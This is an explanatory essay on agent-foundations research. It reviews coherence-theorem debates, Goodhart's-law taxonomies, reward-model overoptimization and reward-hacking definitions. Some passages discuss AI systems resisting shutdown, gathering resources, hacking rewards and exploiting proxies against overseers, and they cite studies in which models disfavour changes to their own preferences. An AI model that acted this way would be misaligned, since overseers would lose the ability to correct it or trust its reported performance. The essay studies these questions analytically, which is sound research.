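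If proofs are becoming easier to produce, choosing what to define may now be limiting the field. In March 2026 a LessWrong user asked *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. A researcher who works with David Lorell replied that they tried to hand something to a language model about once a day. The researcher found the models useful for finding known results, and occasionally for combining a few of them into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new the models were "almost always useless", because they strung together relevant words in ways that made no sense. According to a follow-up answer written after more capable models came out, the new models were definitely better at what earlier models could already do, but it was still undecided whether they could do novel theory.

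Resolution's founders reach a similar view from a more hopeful starting point. They are betting heavily on automated research, but they write that the hardest part of mathematics "may be choosing good definitions", and that AI models don't yet have the judgment of the best human researchers. They expect models to acquire that judgment eventually but worry that this may come too late. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) also welcomes AI's skill at proofs, but warns that a rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

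Levine's experience suggests that AI can choose research questions too. One night in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced about 200 pages of open problems while Levine slept. Sol then checked which were really open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety, and the problems that passed became the start of a public list. Writing a good problem in existing terms is easier than inventing a concept like mutual information, but the two skills overlap, and the difference may not last.

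Definitions remain the more likely bottleneck for now because nobody has a checker for them. Lean can reject a faulty proof in seconds, which gives an AI system a clear signal to learn from. To reject a faulty definition of "agent", researchers have to compare it with cases they understand, prove things about it and see whether the results make sense. AI systems can speed up much of that by looking for counterexamples and by testing, as Wentworth recommends, whether a list of requirements picks out one definition or many. But they also make it easier to fall into the trap Adam Shimi described, because a researcher can now get many correct theorems about an ad hoc definition before anyone asks whether it describes an agent.

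## The record of coherence arguments

Researchers in agent foundations often model a powerful AI as something that maximizes expected utility, although few developers give their systems an explicit utility function. They have usually defended the model with a *coherence argument*, which holds that capable agents will act as if they maximize expected utility because they would otherwise lose things they value. Many readers took the argument as mathematical support for the claim that advanced AI will be dangerous. The dispute that followed is a good test of whether formal scrutiny can correct an influential informal argument.

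### From taxi fares to dangerous AI

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* illustrates the idea with an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. If each taxi ride costs $20, this person will pay $60 to end up where they started, and will then be willing to do it again. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one although together they leave it worse off.

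The full argument runs as follows:

1. If no utility function can represent an agent's choices, the agent will sometimes follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect it cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Advanced AI will therefore act as if it maximizes expected utility.
4. An agent like that will pursue its goals persistently, gather resources and resist attempts to shut it down.
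5. If its goals differ from ours, it will be dangerous.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem that people cite most often dates from the 1940s. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent choosing between *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome some probability. They needed four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
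- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when we mix the same chance of Z into both.
- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher Σ P(o) · u(o).

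The axioms let us work out an agent's utilities from its choices. Suppose an agent prefers $100 to a concert ticket and the ticket to nothing. Set u($100) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0. If the agent is indifferent between the ticket and a 60 percent chance of $100, then u(ticket) = 0.6. A 50 percent chance of the ticket is worth 0.3, so the agent must prefer a 40 percent chance of $100, which is worth 0.4.

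The theorem is a way to summarize choices compactly. It doesn't involve money pumps or other losses, and it doesn't restrict what the outcomes can be. It also doesn't imply that any real agent satisfies the axioms, or that an agent that satisfies them calculates utilities internally.

### The creature that twitches

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued against step 4 by using the freedom to choose what counts as an outcome. A creature that lies on the ground twitching maximizes expected utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. By the same reasoning, someone who buys a flight to Paris and another one home hasn't necessarily been money-pumped, because they may have wanted a week in Paris.

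AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that if coherence rules out no behaviour, it can't rule out behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed. Shah still thought people would probably build goal-directed AI, but for reasons unrelated to the theorem. As a sanity check, he considered a world without chance, where most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are irrelevant and the rest require roughly that the agent rank its options consistently. He thought it would be very odd if we could infer from this alone that an AI will take over the world.

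In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts the original argument's logic but replies that a system is goal-directed when attributing a goal to it is the shortest way to predict its behaviour well. The twitching creature's utility function has to list every twitch, so it is no shorter than a plain record of the behaviour. This definition is reasonable, but it leaves open whether advanced AI will be goal-directed.

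Another critic of Shah argued that training would supply what was missing. If developers reward an AI for later outcomes, training will remove strategies that run in circles, because they score badly, and will also remove any preference for circling. That is plausible, but it relies on a fact about how developers train AI, and the coherence argument was supposed to work without such facts.

### A force towards coherence

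Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objected that Shah had treated a question about probability as one about logic. Coherence arguments can matter without ruling out any behaviour if they make some behaviours more likely.

Grace imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for coming only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could say it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if its internal mechanisms favour both better memberships and saving money, and weigh the two inconsistently from one choice to the next, the assistant and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses. Competitors that waste less may also replace it.

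She expects such changes to leave an agent close to where it started. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to start valuing some elaborate sequence of trades. It will then pursue its existing aims more effectively because it wastes less effort working against itself.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this force is, and points out that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Her example is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, this choice implies that

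0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million).

Yet many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million, which implies the reverse. No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices.

Her version of the argument is weaker than the original but more useful, because researchers can look for the force by measuring whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable. She acknowledges that it applies only to systems with something like preferences inside them.

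### The missing theorem

Shah's objection did not challenge step 1. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley checked the theorems cited for that step and found that none of them supported it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Leonard Savage start from axioms about preference and don't involve dominated strategies. *Dutch book* arguments show that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose money whatever happens, but these arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. The *complete class theorem* does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

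Completeness is therefore the axiom that needs a defence. The person torn between law and music violates it, since an extra hundred dollars from the law firm doesn't settle the choice. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is making a mistake. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield call incomplete preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life and want a decision theory that allows them. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), Lederman presents a puzzle about how agents with incomplete preferences should choose under uncertainty, and asks whether it shows that rationality requires completeness.

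Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such preferences, which Johan Gustafsson developed in the book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Let A be the law job with the extra hundred dollars, A-minus the same job without it, and B the job in music. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A:

1. Someone offers B in exchange for A. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
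2. Someone then offers A-minus in exchange for B. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.

If it accepts both offers, it has given up a hundred dollars for nothing, even if it knew both offers were coming.

The agent's preferences allow it to accept each offer but never require it to. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it refuses A-minus and keeps B, which is consistent with its preferences because it doesn't prefer A-minus to B. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead, this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness.

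Gustafsson also assumes completeness in his money pumps for the other three axioms, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. But he is arguing that rationality requires the axioms, whereas the AI researchers wanted to predict what advanced AI will do.

Shah agreed that completeness was doubtful but thought Thornley's title was misleading, and proved a small coherence theorem in reply. Suppose an agent names the price it would pay for every possible swap between states of the world. If no loop of swaps extracts money from it, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley answered that this rules out circular preferences without establishing a utility function. An agent that can name a price for every swap also already has something close to complete preferences. Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* complained that one could similarly deny that voting impossibility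 theorems exist by pointing to the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. The comparison is mathematically fair, but people who cited coherence theorems usually left out the completeness assumption, unlike people who cite Arrow, who usually state his assumptions.

### Pizza and contracts

Wentworth and Lorell tried to rescue the conclusion with a different kind of loss. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), they treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

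| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They could agree in advance that John will sometimes allow the swap to anchovy and David will sometimes allow the swap to pepperoni, with the chances set so that they eat anchovy as often as before.

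Suppose that without the agreement John and David would get mushroom on 30 evenings in 100, anchovy on 30 and pepperoni on 40. The agreement might turn ten of the mushroom evenings into anchovy and ten of the anchovy evenings into pepperoni, leaving 20 mushroom, 30 anchovy and 50 pepperoni. John's total utility rises from 210 to 220, and David's from 200 to 210. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

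Thornley replied that the loss comes from the committee's short-sighted veto, not from its incomplete preferences. An agent that foresees both offers can plan to go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni without signing anything, and one that doesn't won't know it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth objected that real agents plan ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley answered that they can still assign probabilities to future offers and compare the resulting lotteries. He conceded that a far-sighted designer might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, though a designer who wanted an agent that allows shutdown could choose not to.

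Sami Petersen proved a general version of Thornley's answer in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The agent rules out any currently acceptable plan that is worse than one it could have followed earlier, and may pick any of the rest. Petersen shows that such an agent never accepts a foreseeable sure loss or passes up a foreseeable sure gain, even under uncertainty. This refutes the claim that agents must have complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

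Wentworth had also suspected that an agent following Thornley's rule would gradually complete its preferences, because each choice restricts the next. Petersen showed that if the agent discovers unexpected choices but no new outcomes, its choices stay as arbitrary as before. If new outcomes appear, some gaps in its preferences may close, but it will always choose arbitrarily between some options. For an agent that foresees its choices, Petersen's argument is more philosophical. A mule that can't compare hay with water must walk towards one of them, and we can then predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred that one all along.

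A reader objected that for shutdown, what the agent does matters more than what it might have done. An agent with incomplete preferences could arbitrarily adopt a plan to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button, then carry it out as firmly as an ordinary maximizer would. Incomplete preferences therefore aren't enough for safety, so Thornley's later shutdown proposal also requires that the agent refuse to give anything up to influence the button.

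### A theorem about final outcomes

Wentworth and Lorell's *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) answers Shah by fixing in advance what the agent can care about. In its model, time passes in steps, each action has only one possible result, and the agent values only the final state.

Suppose a traveller can go free of charge to any of three towns each day, cares only about where they are on Sunday, and always stays in whichever town they are in. Staying in the first town is optimal only if neither of the others is better, and the same holds for the second and third. The behaviour is therefore optimal only if all three towns are equally good, in which case any behaviour would be. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy's optimality requires all final states to be equally good exactly when its inconsistent choices link all those states together.

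This is a real constraint on behaviour that doesn't involve trades or anyone trying to exploit the traveller. It also explains why coherence arguments didn't rule out the twitching creature's behaviour. If utility can depend on each twitch along the way, any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, but far fewer behaviours are optimal if utility depends only on a distant result. The proof fails if the agent is uncertain about its current state, as every real agent is, so the theorem is some way from covering AI systems.

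The theorem also doesn't show that the traveller loses anything. If the traveller can't compare the towns, staying put is sensible by their own standards, and they never end up in a town they like less than one they turned down. Wentworth and Lorell define preferences by behaviour, which is legitimate, but it means the theorem identifies travellers whose choices fit no informative utility function without showing that they have a reason to change.

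Even an agent that is a maximizer need not be dangerous. A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* complained that people move too easily from saying that a utility function can represent an agent to saying that the agent internally maximizes something alarming. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) gives examples of harmless utility functions. A trading program could make the same trade as a ruthless profit-maximizer when that trade is legal, and otherwise make no trade. A chess program can play far better than any person while considering only legal moves. The risk depends on whether developers can train such agents, whether they will want to, and whether the limits will last as the agents become more capable.

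### Measuring coherence in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how coherent 23 language models' stated preferences were. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them.

They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

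Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal curve. If x is ahead by 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all trios of outcomes would form a cycle of preferences like Omohundro's taxi rides, but in the largest models fewer than 1 percent did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

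These results fit Grace's prediction, and Shah's objection doesn't make them trivial, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance. But they don't show that pressure to avoid losses caused the trend. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities were also more alike, and suggested overlapping training data as the reason. A model that learns to imitate fairly consistent writers could become more consistent without anyone penalizing it for losses.

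The study also gives little evidence about completeness, the axiom at the centre of the dispute. It measured completeness by how decisively a model chose, but the model had to answer "A" or "B", so it couldn't decline to compare two outcomes. A model that chose each option half the time might have been indifferent or might have had a gap in its preferences. To distinguish the two, researchers could improve one option slightly, as with the law firm's hundred dollars, and see whether the model starts to choose it reliably.

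The forced choice also affected the study's most widely reported result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, and most of its apparent ranking of nationalities disappeared. A utility function can therefore fit a model's answers well and still partly reflect the format of the questions.

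On step 4 of the argument, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, especially when the change was large. They note that this isn't evidence that models actively resist modification, since the models were only choosing between descriptions.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) divide a model's errors into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which doesn't. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance.

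In these experiments, failures became more incoherent the longer models reasoned and acted. The effect of model size varied, and in several experiments larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This suggests that accidents from erratic behaviour deserve more attention relative to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A larger model can be more incoherent and still make fewer random mistakes, because incoherence is the share of error due to variance. If a model's squared error falls from 16 to 4 and the part due to variance falls from 4 to 2, its incoherence doubles from 25 to 50 percent, although both kinds of error have shrunk.

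The two studies are compatible, because a model could rank outcomes consistently and still fail erratically at a long task, as people do. They show that the word "coherence" has referred to at least two properties. The coherence argument depends on both, since an AI that ranks outcomes perfectly is much less dangerous if it can't act on the ranking for long.

### Did mathematics cause the confusion?

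Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem was always correct, and its axioms were in print. The mistake came when writers applied the result to the world, summarizing a family of theorems in a sentence or two of English that left out the assumption of completeness. Shah defends such summaries, arguing that no English version of a theorem can list every assumption. That is true, but the missing assumption was the one most open to doubt, and the names of famous theorems made the summary look much safer than it was.

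Written axioms also made the mistake easier to fix. Thornley could check each theorem against the claim it was supposed to support, and Petersen could settle by proof whether incomplete preferences lead to avoidable losses. Shah had already exposed part of the mistake without mathematics, using the example of a twitching creature, several years before Thornley's post. Formal work added a precise description of agents that avoid dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility, and Thornley used agents of this kind to design his shutdown proposal.

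However, the correction was slow: by Thornley's account, the error lasted more than a decade in a community that prized mathematical care. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* describes the chilly reception its author got for questioning the argument about ten years ago, and says that many people on the edges of AI safety probably still believe some version of it. Soares hoped that once someone had cleared up a confusion, others could easily avoid it, as students do with infinity. But students can learn Cantor's definitions from a textbook, while anyone who wants to know what coherence theorems imply still has to piece it together from forum posts and their comments.

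The debate has also shifted attention away from decision theory. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* (2023), Bales suggests that working out what goals, if any, an advanced AI is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than modeling how it makes decisions. To do that, researchers will have to study how developers train AI systems and how the trained systems behave.

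## The record of Goodhart taxonomies

In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had long correlated with it. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) report in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that in most cases the correlation broke down once the banks targeted the quantity. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that any statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

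The proverb doesn't explain why the failure happens, so it is little help in preventing it. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant, one of the researchers behind logical induction, distinguished four mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave a simple model of each. In these models, someone has a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and accepts only options that score above some threshold on M.

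### Four mechanisms

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for error. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get better players than one who picks at random, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best. If height is the only information, the coach should still choose the tallest candidate but expect a less skilled player than the height suggests. A more accurate metric would reduce this shortfall, but only a perfect one would remove it.

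*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary values fails for extreme ones. When sugar was scarce, a taste for it led our ancestors to nourishing food. The same taste makes people less healthy when they can buy as much sugar as they like. The remedy is to settle for a high score within the range where people have seen the metric work.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the metric in a way that does nothing for the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' marks by altering them, without teaching the students anything. Before intervening, people should check that raising the metric will also advance the goal. A college that only selects students with high marks avoids this particular mistake, because it doesn't change anyone's marks.

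*Adversarial* Goodhart, the variant with the weakest remedies, involves a second agent with different aims. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Keeping the metric secret can help against employees or suppliers, but it probably wouldn't work for long against an AI system more capable than its overseers.

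### When error is harmless

We can calculate how much a high score should disappoint us. If the metric is the goal plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

With both variances equal to 1, a score of 4 predicts a goal value of 2, and the other 2 points are expected error. Reducing the error's variance to 0.25 raises the prediction to 3.2. In both cases a higher score predicts a higher goal value, so the best policy is still to choose the option with the highest score.

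The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law, because the metric was imperfect before anyone optimized it and is no worse at the top of the range. The objection is fair for the normally distributed case, but selecting for error can do much more damage when the error has a different distribution.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. Suppose the goal is still normal, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. Its variance is only 0.75, so by the usual standard the metric has become more accurate. Yet the average goal value of the options that pass a threshold is now very different:

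| Threshold on the metric | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

An error above 10 occurs once in a thousand options, while a goal value above 10 almost never occurs. A very high score therefore nearly always comes from a huge error on an ordinary option. A stricter threshold helps up to a point, but tightening it further loses the gains.

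El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the metric can become misleading among the top scorers. Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1, the error has the same kind of tail as before, and the threshold is 10. A worthless option needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and a perfect one needs at least 9. With this kind of tail, the larger the minimum error needed, the further the errors that reach it exceed it on average. The worthless options that pass therefore have an average score of 15, compared with 14.5 for the perfect ones, so ranking the options that pass by score tends to favor the worse ones.

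For errors like these, they estimate how selective people can be before selection backfires. If the correlation between metric and goal is 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half of the options. At 0.99, it is the top 14 percent. Safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't apply to every heavy-tailed error. If a few options are so much better than the rest that the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the metric becomes more reliable among the highest-scoring options.

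### Weak, strong and benign

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect *weak* when the correlation among top scorers falls to about zero, and *strong* when it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, base their definitions mainly on the goal itself:

| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The goal approaches its maximum and the metric stays informative |
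| Benign | The goal approaches its maximum, but its correlation with the metric falls to zero |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The case with two normal distributions is benign. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is heavy-tailed, the outcome is strong by the 2024 definition, because the correlation turns negative, but weak by the 2025 definition, because the goal only falls back to its average. Anyone quoting either paper's conclusion without its definitions could easily misreport it.

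Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome stays benign. But they construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to occur on bad options, and the goal falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts the goal to a quarter of its value for one error distribution, and to a sixteenth for another with a lighter tail. So heavier tails are reliably worse only when errors are independent of the goal.

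### Measuring overoptimization

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring how far a reward model drifts from what people want would require an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on the results. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

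They used two methods. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the optimized model's answers had moved from the original model's by the *KL divergence*:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the new probability of an answer and Q(x) the old one. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that these curves fit the gold score well:

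- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n would start at 0, peak at 1 when d is 2 (the best of about 150 answers), and return to 0 when d is 4 (the best of about 24 million). The proxy score would still be rising at that point.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline. Larger language models gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more.

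They then used Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy to interpret the curves. They read α partly as a sign of regressional Goodhart, since error makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's. They attributed the later decline, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a proxy. The measurements are therefore a poor guide to what much more capable models would do.

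### The limits of a KL penalty

Developers commonly try to prevent overoptimization by subtracting a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that training maximizes

average reward − λ × KL.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that penalizing KL divergence from the original model can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives a certain useless answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 10,000. If training makes the answer appear once in a thousand times, the average reward rises by about 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers, so the penalty does little to prevent this change, which makes the model no more useful.

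With heavy enough tails, a model can earn unlimited reward this way while staying as close as we like to the original. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and distance would more likely grow together. They also prove that relaxing the penalty lets the goal rise without limit if the goal has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

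To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings to which one of the models gave extremely high scores, but using the best one 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13.

This is reassuring about the worst case, but it doesn't explain Gao and colleagues' result, since light-tailed, independent errors should not make the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the quality of the answer. In their example, a metric is exactly right about very good and very bad options but noisy about middling ones. Middling options with lucky errors are then far more common than exceptional options, so the goal's value stays near 1 however high the threshold is.

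Developers can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward, but this can introduce a new error. A trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Did the taxonomy predict anything?

Manheim and Garrabrant offered models and examples but did not test them. Their regressional model does, however, predict that with normal errors, the gold score should rise whenever the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues saw it fall instead, so they could conclude that some other effect was involved. They could not have concluded this from Strathern's proverb, which fits a smaller improvement than expected and a collapse equally well.

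The next step was closer to classifying failures after they happened, while the successful advance prediction came from a curve fitted to data. Gao and colleagues expected extremal effects to explain the decline, but their curves can't confirm this. They also noted that causal Goodhart would have looked much like regressional Goodhart in their data. Kwa and colleagues' example is even harder to classify, because it involves only selection for error, which defines the regressional variant, yet the goal stops improving. The four labels describe how a metric fails, but not the tails of the error or the error's relation to the goal, and how badly the metric fails depends on both.

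Sorting Goodhart failures into types is still useful when it changes what people do. A more accurate exam helps a college that is choosing students, but it won't help if teachers alter the marks. But the taxonomy covers only metrics that deteriorate under optimization, so it leaves out metrics like health cost, which was an inaccurate measure of Black patients' needs before anyone optimized it.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also found the adversarial category too broad, and proposed testing the scheme by sorting a large collection of known failures. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already described that category as less clear than the others, and that later work had tried to improve it. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* divides the causes differently. By Wentworth's test for ad hoc definitions, a reasonable alternative like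 this suggests that the intuitions behind Goodhart's law don't determine one correct set of categories.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, the same problem is called *reward hacking*. A system earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some way of behaving scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

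Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, the proxy and the owner's reward form an unhackable pair, as long as each room is either cleaned or not, with nothing in between. The proxy sometimes gives different scores to outcomes the owner values equally, but it never reverses the owner's preference. If the proxy counts only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

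Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. The proxy gives 0.1 points a day to a robot that cleans only the attic, at random on one day in ten, and 0 to one that cleans only the kitchen, every day. The owner would give them 0.1 and 1, and so would rank them the other way round. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the system may use any random strategy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every strategy identically.

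The theorem gives good reason to doubt that leaving details out of a goal is automatically safe. But under the definition, a proxy fails if scoring better on it could ever make things worse, and almost every proxy fails, including many that would work well. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work look for proxies that are safe with high probability or under limited optimization.

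*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference behaviour, such as that of an existing model, and it is hackable if the behaviour that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference behaviour. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the falling gold scores show hacking as soon as the decline begins, whereas under Laidlaw's the proxy is hackable only if full optimization leaves the model worse than it was at the start. A developer choosing when to stop training needs to know when the decline begins, while someone deciding whether to optimize at all may care more about whether the model ends up worse than it started.

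### Whose goal is G?

Thomas and Uminsky summarize the four variants in their paper on the social harms of metrics, but group their own cases under other headings, such as gaming and short-term thinking. In one of these cases, English hospitals in the 2000s had a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90 percent of patients seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they had been.

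They recommend using several metrics together, combining them with people's own accounts, and involving those whom the metrics affect. The regressional formula supports using several metrics. If two metrics have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, their average has an error variance of 0.5, so an average score of 4 predicts a goal value of about 2.7 instead of 2. The patients' survey shows the use of people's own accounts, since it exposed a failure that the target had hidden.

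All of these models assume that a true goal exists. Manheim and Garrabrant represent it as a function that assigns a number to every state of the world, and Thomas and Uminsky call it "what you really care about". Gao and colleagues had a true goal only because they built one, and they note that real human judges may fail to express what people want. If people disagree about what fairness requires, as ProPublica and Northpointe did, there is no single true goal for a metric to diverge from.

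This objection does less damage to the taxonomy than to the theorems. Even without a complete theory of good medicine, people can see that moving a stretcher into a hallway doesn't create a bed. But someone has to put numbers on the goal to say that it has fallen to its average or minimum. When people disagree about the goal, researchers can repeat the calculation for each side's version. A metric that fails on every version is bad regardless of who is right, but if it fails on only some, people still have to make a choice about values.

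Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that developers can never fully formalize what they intend, and that nobody can know in advance how much optimization will turn a small gap between intention and objective into a disaster. They therefore call for a limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI. Gao and colleagues did predict how the gold score would behave, so the breaking point can sometimes be known in advance. But they could check their predictions against a gold model, which developers who train a system for the public do not have.

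## The record of incentive analysis

A developer who rewards a recommendation system for clicks may get a system that finds better posts, or one that changes its users so that they click more. The second outcome is a case of causal Goodhart. Incentive analysis is an attempt to predict such outcomes before training, using a diagram of the system and its surroundings. Researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and elsewhere applied it to both fairness and AI safety from the start, so we can compare how well the same mathematics has worked in each field.

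### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw an agent's situation as a graph with three kinds of node:

- **Decision:** what the agent chooses, such as which posts to show.
- **Utility:** what the agent's training rewards, such as clicks.
- **Structure:** everything else that matters, such as the user's opinions.

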